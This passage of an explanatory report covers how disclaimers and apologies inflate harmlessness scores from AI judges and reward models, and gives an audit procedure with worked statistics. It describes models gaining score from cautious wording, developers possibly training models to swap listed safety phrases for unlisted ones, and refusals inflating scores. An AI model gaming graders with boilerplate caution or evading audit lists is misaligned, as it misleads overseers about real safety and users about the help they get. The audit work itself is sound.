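| Beans: adopting it almost completely | 68% → 79% (p = 0.02) | 47% → 39% (p = 0.2) |

People with the disclaimer ignored bad advice more often in every row, but the evidence is borderline. The study made 36 comparisons like these across three kinds of intervention, so a few p-values near 0.05 are unsurprising. The disclaimer also didn't significantly improve final accuracy on either task.

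If the logic result is real and carries over to medical advice, a disclaimer would reduce the share of people following bad advice from 56% to 44%, preventing about a fifth of the harm (12 / 56 = 21%). Correcting the advice would prevent nearly all of it. A disclaimer should then get about a fifth as much credit as a corrected dose, but the invented scorer gave the overdose answer 80% as much for an apology. Such a scorer would be rewarding a real effect with about four times too much credit.

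Even a fifth is probably too high an estimate for everyday use. The participants had just worked through each question, could earn a bonus for correct answers, and saw the reminder only four times. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a fixed disclaimer they constantly see. Their reminder also includes an instruction to the reader, unlike "I am not a doctor."

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* reports a negative result from a randomised trial of the notice that ChatGPT users see every day. In the trial, 186 medical students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis. Only some of the students saw the warning. But the trial was too small to contradict the logic result. Even with equal groups and independent answers, it could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 12 percentage points, which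 is the size of the effect on the logic questions.

Asking people whether a disclaimer influenced them is a poor substitute for watching what they do. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short passages of advice and say how much the disclaimer had swayed them, from 1 to 5. The average influence rating was between 3.23 and 3.40 for passages with a disclaimer, depending on its placement, and 3.12 for passages without one. Since people reported almost as much influence when there was no disclaimer, we can learn very little from these ratings. In their comments, some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence in the information.

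A disclaimer can also do harm by putting people off good advice. If one answer in 20 is wrong and a disclaimer reduces reliance on all answers equally, it discourages readers from using 19 correct answers for every wrong one. Information that helps readers tell correct answers from wrong ones avoids this. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding sources made participants rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones.

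Specific cautions may have larger effects. In a study of over 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026, *Directional AI Advice*) randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached cautions, such as warnings about side effects, to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Access lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, so the estimated drop in prescriptions among users is about 27 points.

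Both changes match the direction of the advice, but the researchers randomised access to the whole chatbot rather than to the cautions alone. Patients may also have changed what they asked for because they understood their symptoms better. Going without a prescription is not necessarily a benefit. Chen, Li and colleagues found no sign of worse health in the short term, but they couldn't rule out that some of those patients had needed the medicine.

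## Auditing a reported harmlessness gain

Expert checks and trials are too slow to run on every answer, so an audit of a new model has to combine them with faster tests that edit the answers. Suppose a language-model judge gives the old version of an assistant an average of 60 out of 100 for harmlessness and the new version 72. The audit estimates how much of this 12-point gain would remain if both versions used safety signals equally often. Wording alone could plausibly produce a gain of this size. With one judge, adding an apology to every answer from one assistant shifted its win rate by 15 points, though win rates and average scores are on different scales.

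### The procedure

1. Both versions answer the same prompts under the same settings. The tester reruns the old version instead of reusing its published score, because developers change their prompts and graders between releases.
2. Before seeing any scores, the tester lists the phrases that count as signals and those that count as protective information. The phrases should come from both versions' answers to a separate set of prompts, so that the list includes the new version's favourites.
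3. A rewriter strips the listed signals from both sets of answers.
4. Starting again from the original answers, the tester adds a standard signal to every answer that lacks one.
5. The same scorer rates all six sets (two versions, each as written, stripped and with signals) in random order and without version labels.
6. Experts check a random sample of the stripped answers with a measure of hazard, such as the largest dose a reader could take while following the answer.

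Unlike the two-by-two test, the audit involves no editing of the hazard. Any difference in hazard comes from the two versions themselves.

### Splitting the 12 points

These are the invented results:

| | Old version | New version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 60 | 72 | 12 |
| Signals stripped | 58 | 63 | 5 |
| Signals on every answer | 68 | 74 | 6 |

Without signals, the new version is ahead by 5 points, so the signals account for the other 7. With signals on every answer, it is ahead by 6, which leaves 6 for the signals. Both calculations are correct:

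12 = 5 + (72 − 63) − (60 − 58) = 5 + 7

12 = 6 + (68 − 60) − (74 − 72) = 6 + 6

The two calculations differ because going from no signals to signals on every answer raises the old version's average by 10 points and the new version's by 11. The extra point depends on the new content and the signals together. The first calculation includes it in the signals' effect, and the second includes it in the content's effect. A developer who plans to remove boilerplate from both versions needs the first calculation, and one who must put a disclaimer on every answer needs the second.

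The table also gives a rough check on the edits. Signals add 2 of a possible 10 points to the old version's score and 9 of a possible 11 to the new version's. If signals add the same number of points to every answer from a given version, about 20% of the old answers and 82% of the new ones should contain them. If only 40% of the new answers do, either the signals appear in the answers where they add the most points or the rewriter is also removing something else.

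Unequal shares can also bias the comparison. Suppose the rewriter polishes every answer it edits, and this adds 3 points to each answer's score. The polish would then raise the new version's average by about 2.5 points but the old version's by only 0.6, so the surviving gain would look 1.9 points too large. Testers should therefore send every answer through the rewriter, even those with nothing to strip, as in the two-by-two test.

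The range can be much wider than 5 to 6. In the earlier invented paracetamol scores, an answer recommending an overdose gets 1.0 without a signal and 1.8 with one, while a correct answer gets 2.0 and 2.2. Suppose half of the old version's answers recommend the overdose and none has a signal, while all of the new version's answers are correct and have one. The average rises from 1.5 to 2.2, a gain of 0.7. With signals stripped from every answer, the gain is 0.5, or 71% of the original. With a signal added to every answer that lacks one, it is 0.2, or 29%. The reduction in overdose recommendations is the same in both cases, but the stripped figure is the better guide here because the scorer penalises an overdose less when the answer includes an apology.

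Testers should therefore publish all three rows of the table and describe the result as "5 to 6 of the 12 points remain when both versions use signals equally". Reporting only the midpoint, here 5.5, would be misleading, particularly when the range is wide.

The two figures also aren't strict limits. Suppose that adding signals helps the new answer 5 points more than the old one on 60% of prompts, and 5 points less on the other 40%. The average difference is still 1 point, but adding signals to both answers only on the first group of prompts would give a gain of 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 8 points. Testers can look for such patterns by reporting results separately for each kind of prompt.

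### Refusals

The rewriter would strip every word of a full refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that," leaving nothing to score. One solution is to replace every full refusal in the edited sets with the same sentence, "I can't help with that." The score then still reflects the decision to refuse but not how the refusal was worded.

Partial refusals need separate treatment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes cases where the model refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail. In one case, it declined to give a dose for an injection, then described how to make the injection safer. The tester needs to remove the refusal and score the detail that remains. An answer should count as a full refusal only if nothing usable is left.

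Even with fixed wording, more frequent refusals can account for most of the surviving gain. Suppose a bare refusal scores 100, and the old version refuses 10% of prompts while the new one refuses 20%. If the stripped averages are 58 and 63, the other answers average 53.3 and 53.8, so nearly all of the 5-point gain comes from refusing more often. This is an improvement if the extra refusals are to requests for help with poisoning someone, but not if they are to questions about toothache.

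Testers can score each answer by the hazardous content it discloses, but that score alone would favour a model that refuses everything, so they also have to report a usefulness score.

Another way is to report refusal rates separately for harmful and harmless prompts, alongside the content scores. This produces several numbers instead of one, but readers can see whether a developer has improved safety by accepting unnecessary refusals.

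Analysing only the answered prompts introduces selection bias, although it avoids having to score refusals. Suppose the old version of a model answers 60 everyday prompts with an average score of 80 and 40 dangerous ones with an average of 30, for an overall average of 60. The new version gives the same answers, except that it refuses 30 of the dangerous prompts. Its remaining 70 answers average 73, so the score rises by 13 points even though no answer has improved.

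Comparing only the 70 prompts that both versions answered gives a gain of zero, which is correct for those prompts but ignores the 30 dangerous answers that the new version no longer gives. The bias can also make a better model look worse. If the new version gives safe partial answers to difficult prompts that the old one refused, those prompts now count towards its average and may lower it.

Reporting refusal rates separately and scoring all answers by content is probably the best combination. Comparing answers to the prompts that both versions answered can then help show whether the answers themselves changed.

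### Paired differences and clusters

Both versions answer the same prompts, so the tester should calculate the gain for each prompt and then average. A difficult prompt tends to lower both scores, and the subtraction removes much of that shared effect. Suppose the stripped scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and the two versions' scores on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6. The standard deviation of the differences is

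25 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6)) = 22.4

With 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval for the stripped gain is 5 ± 1.4 points. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would widen it to ± 2.2 points. The tester can get an interval for the signals' contribution the same way, by subtracting each prompt's stripped gain from its gain as written.

These intervals assume that each prompt supplies one independent difference. Developers often collect several answers to one prompt or generate many conversations from one scenario. Anthropic's test of influence operations for Fable 5.1, for example, uses 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3 (an assumed figure), the 160 conversations carry about as much information as

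160 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 43

independent ones. A simple remedy is to average the conversations within each scenario and calculate the interval from the 16 averages.

### Reward Auditor's test

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, developed a significance test that suits this kind of data. They began with pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, and used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the gap between a reward model's two scores into its confidence in the better answer. They then altered the prompts or the answers, for instance by adding typos or changing the format, and measured how far the confidence fell in each pair. From these differences they calculated

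effect size = average difference / standard deviation of the differences

t = effect size × √(number of pairs)

To check whether t could be this large by chance, the test flips the sign of each difference at random and recalculates t, repeating this many times. If the alteration has no systematic effect, a fall in confidence is as likely as an equal rise, so the flipped data should look like the real data. If c of B rounds give a t at least as large as the original, the p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1). For example, with 4 of 999 rounds, p = 0.005.

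Zang and colleagues counted a reward model as unsuitable only if the p-value was below the significance level and the effect size was above a preset tolerance. The second condition matters because the t-statistic grows with the number of pairs, so even a trivial effect becomes significant in a large enough dataset.

They applied the test to 26 reward models with ten alterations, five to the prompts and five to the answers. In their table for ordinary chat, confidence fell significantly for 22 of the models on at least one alteration. It fell for 15 models on both kinds of alteration, although the paper's text gives 21. Translating the answers affected all 22, and replacing words with synonyms affected 20. Results were worse for chat and safety prompts than for mathematics and code.

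None of the ten alterations adds an apology or a disclaimer, so these results don't show how reward models treat safety signals. Some of the lost confidence may also be appropriate. Zang and colleagues describe their stylistic changes as preserving meaning, but elsewhere they say that synonyms and translation alter the "semantic core" of an answer.

They also checked whether the results predict what happens in training. They used each of the five lowest-risk and five highest-risk reward models to train one assistant on clean data and another on altered data, and GPT-4o then compared the two assistants. The more sensitive the reward model was, the worse the assistant trained on altered data did against the one trained on clean data (a rank correlation of −0.881). Choosing models from the extremes makes the correlation look stronger than it would be across all 26 models, but the direction is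 plausible.

The test in *Reward Auditor* would need changes to audit a harmlessness gain. First, it should look for changes in confidence in both directions. It detects only falls, so it did not flag an effect size of −0.489 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model in Wang and colleagues' search, when the answers got a more structured format, although it did flag an effect smaller in magnitude, 0.449, for synonyms. Second, when there are several answers per prompt, the tester should flip the signs of all the differences from that prompt together.

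The tolerance should also be in score points, because dividing by the standard deviation can make a tiny but consistent change look large. A signal that adds 0.1 points to almost every answer, with a standard deviation of 0.05, has an effect size of 2, while the 5-point gain in the example has an effect size of 0.22.

### Many signals and a threshold

Testing whether the stripped gain is above zero takes one test per baseline, but finding which of 20 signals produced the rest of the gain takes 20. If none of the signals has an effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

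The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than

0.05 × its position in the list / number of tests

When the signals are ranked from smallest p-value to largest, the last one whose p-value is within its limit counts as a finding, as do all those before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the findings should be false. Suppose a tester examines ten signals, the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.05. The first five limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the first four signals count as findings.

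Zang and colleagues use a version that divides each limit by the estimated probability that the alteration has no effect. An estimate of 0.5 for the fifth signal would double its limit to 0.050, and the signal would pass too. This version finds more real effects when they are concentrated in one group, such as apologies, but its results also depend on how good the estimates are.

The tester also has to decide beforehand what counts as a real gain. One rule might require the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 2 points under both baselines. With intervals of ± 1.4, the example passes, since the lower ends are 3.6 and 4.6. Another rule might require at least half of the reported gain to remain under both baselines. The example fails this one, because 5 out of 12 is 42%. Both rules are reasonable, so a developer who chose between them after seeing the scores could get whichever verdict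 it wanted.

### Training against the list

A developer that knows the signal list could train its model to avoid the listed phrases. This does no harm if the phrases disappear, but the model may replace "I am not a doctor" with an equivalent that isn't on the list. The audit would then count the points for the replacement as part of the surviving gain.

An outside auditor could publish half of the signal wordings, keep the rest secret, and compare how the use of each half changes from the old version to the new one. If the published phrases become rare while the secret ones become common, the developer has probably trained against the published list. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar precaution for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak sets came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had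 not used to generate training data.

However, outsiders can't criticise a secret list, and a developer may work out the phrases on it after a few audits. The problem can also arise without any intent to cheat. If the reward model used in training gives higher scores to cautious wording in general, reinforcement learning will make whichever cautious phrases score well more common, whether or not they are on anyone's list.

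### Deleting something useful

Stripping safety signals from the answers may also remove protective information. This would penalise the version that gives more useful warnings, which may well be the safer one. The tester can strip the answers twice, first removing only the clear signals and then also disputed phrases such as "always check the leaflet". If 7 points of the gain remain after the first pass and 5 after the second, 2 points depend on the disputed phrases.

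The set with signals added provides another check because nobody deletes anything to make it. If the gain is much smaller in the stripped set than in this one, the rewriter may have removed useful warnings, but signals could also be worth more in one version's answers than in the other's. The experts can settle some cases by comparing the answers before and after stripping, but they can't tell this way whether readers act on a reminder to check the leaflet.

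### Signals that nobody listed

The surviving gain may come from courteous phrasing, extra length or some other feature missing from the list. A search like Wang and colleagues' could look for features that raise the score and are more common in the new version's stripped answers, but it would probably miss some.

The hazard check is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on the list. Suppose experts examine both versions' stripped answers to 200 prompts and find hazardous content in 36 of the old answers and 24 of the new ones. Both answers are hazardous on 16 prompts, only the old one on 20, and only the new one on 8. The share of hazardous answers has fallen by 6 ± 5 percentage points (approximate 95% interval).

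This is some evidence of a real improvement, but the fall could be from about 1 to 11 points. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take around 1,300 prompts, or 2,600 expert readings. If the hazard sample shows no improvement and its interval is narrow, the gain that remains in the scorer's results probably comes from features that nobody listed.

### What developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes the model as broadly comparable to Claude Opus 5 and does not claim an overall harmlessness gain. It reports that Opus 5.5 responded harmlessly to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. It rarely refused harmless requests. METR (2026), which tests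 AI models, also evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release, but focused on the model's effect on AI research and did not try to assess its alignment.

The card for Fable 5.1, published three weeks earlier, defines the harmless response rate as the share of harmful prompts for which the response did not facilitate the requested harm. Anthropic tested prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. It ran the model through its API without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), and also with the one used on its consumer site, claude.ai.

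| | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses, API | 94.67% | 96.34% |
| Harmless responses, claude.ai | 99.53% | 98.54% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts, API | 0% | 0.09% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts, claude.ai | 0.34% | 0.47% |

Fable 5.1 is behind Opus 5 on the API but ahead on claude.ai, so even the direction of the change depends on the instructions.

Anthropic's grading appears to take account of content, because many of the answers it flagged discouraged drug use but still contained procedural detail. The discouraging words may still have kept other answers from being flagged, and only a comparison with those words removed could show whether they did.

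The results for longer conversations are less precise. On the API, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout in 60% (± 14) of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 54% (± 14) for its predecessor, Mythos 5. If the two results are independent, the 6-point difference has a margin of about ± 20 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. Pairing the conversations by scenario might narrow that margin.

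OpenAI's main measure for GPT-6 Astra is the safe completion rate, the share of responses and actions that don't violate its safety policies. The test prompts represent difficult conversations from real use, and OpenAI warns that the error rates are not typical of ordinary traffic. Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on these tests. OpenAI also warns that scores in earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

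OpenAI reports separately that Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests or to add excessive or judgmental caveats. If Astra also adds fewer caveats to its answers to harmful requests, and the grader rewards caveats, the reported improvement would understate the real one. Neither condition follows from the result for harmless requests.

Neither the harmless response rate nor the safe completion rate, as the developers define them, controls for safety signals. Fable 5.1's harmless response rates with and without the claude.ai instructions would be a good first case for an audit. The instructions raise the rate by 4.9 points without changing the model, and they could do this by changing what the answers disclose, how cautious they sound, or both. Anthropic could test this by removing the safety signals from both sets of answers and grading them again.
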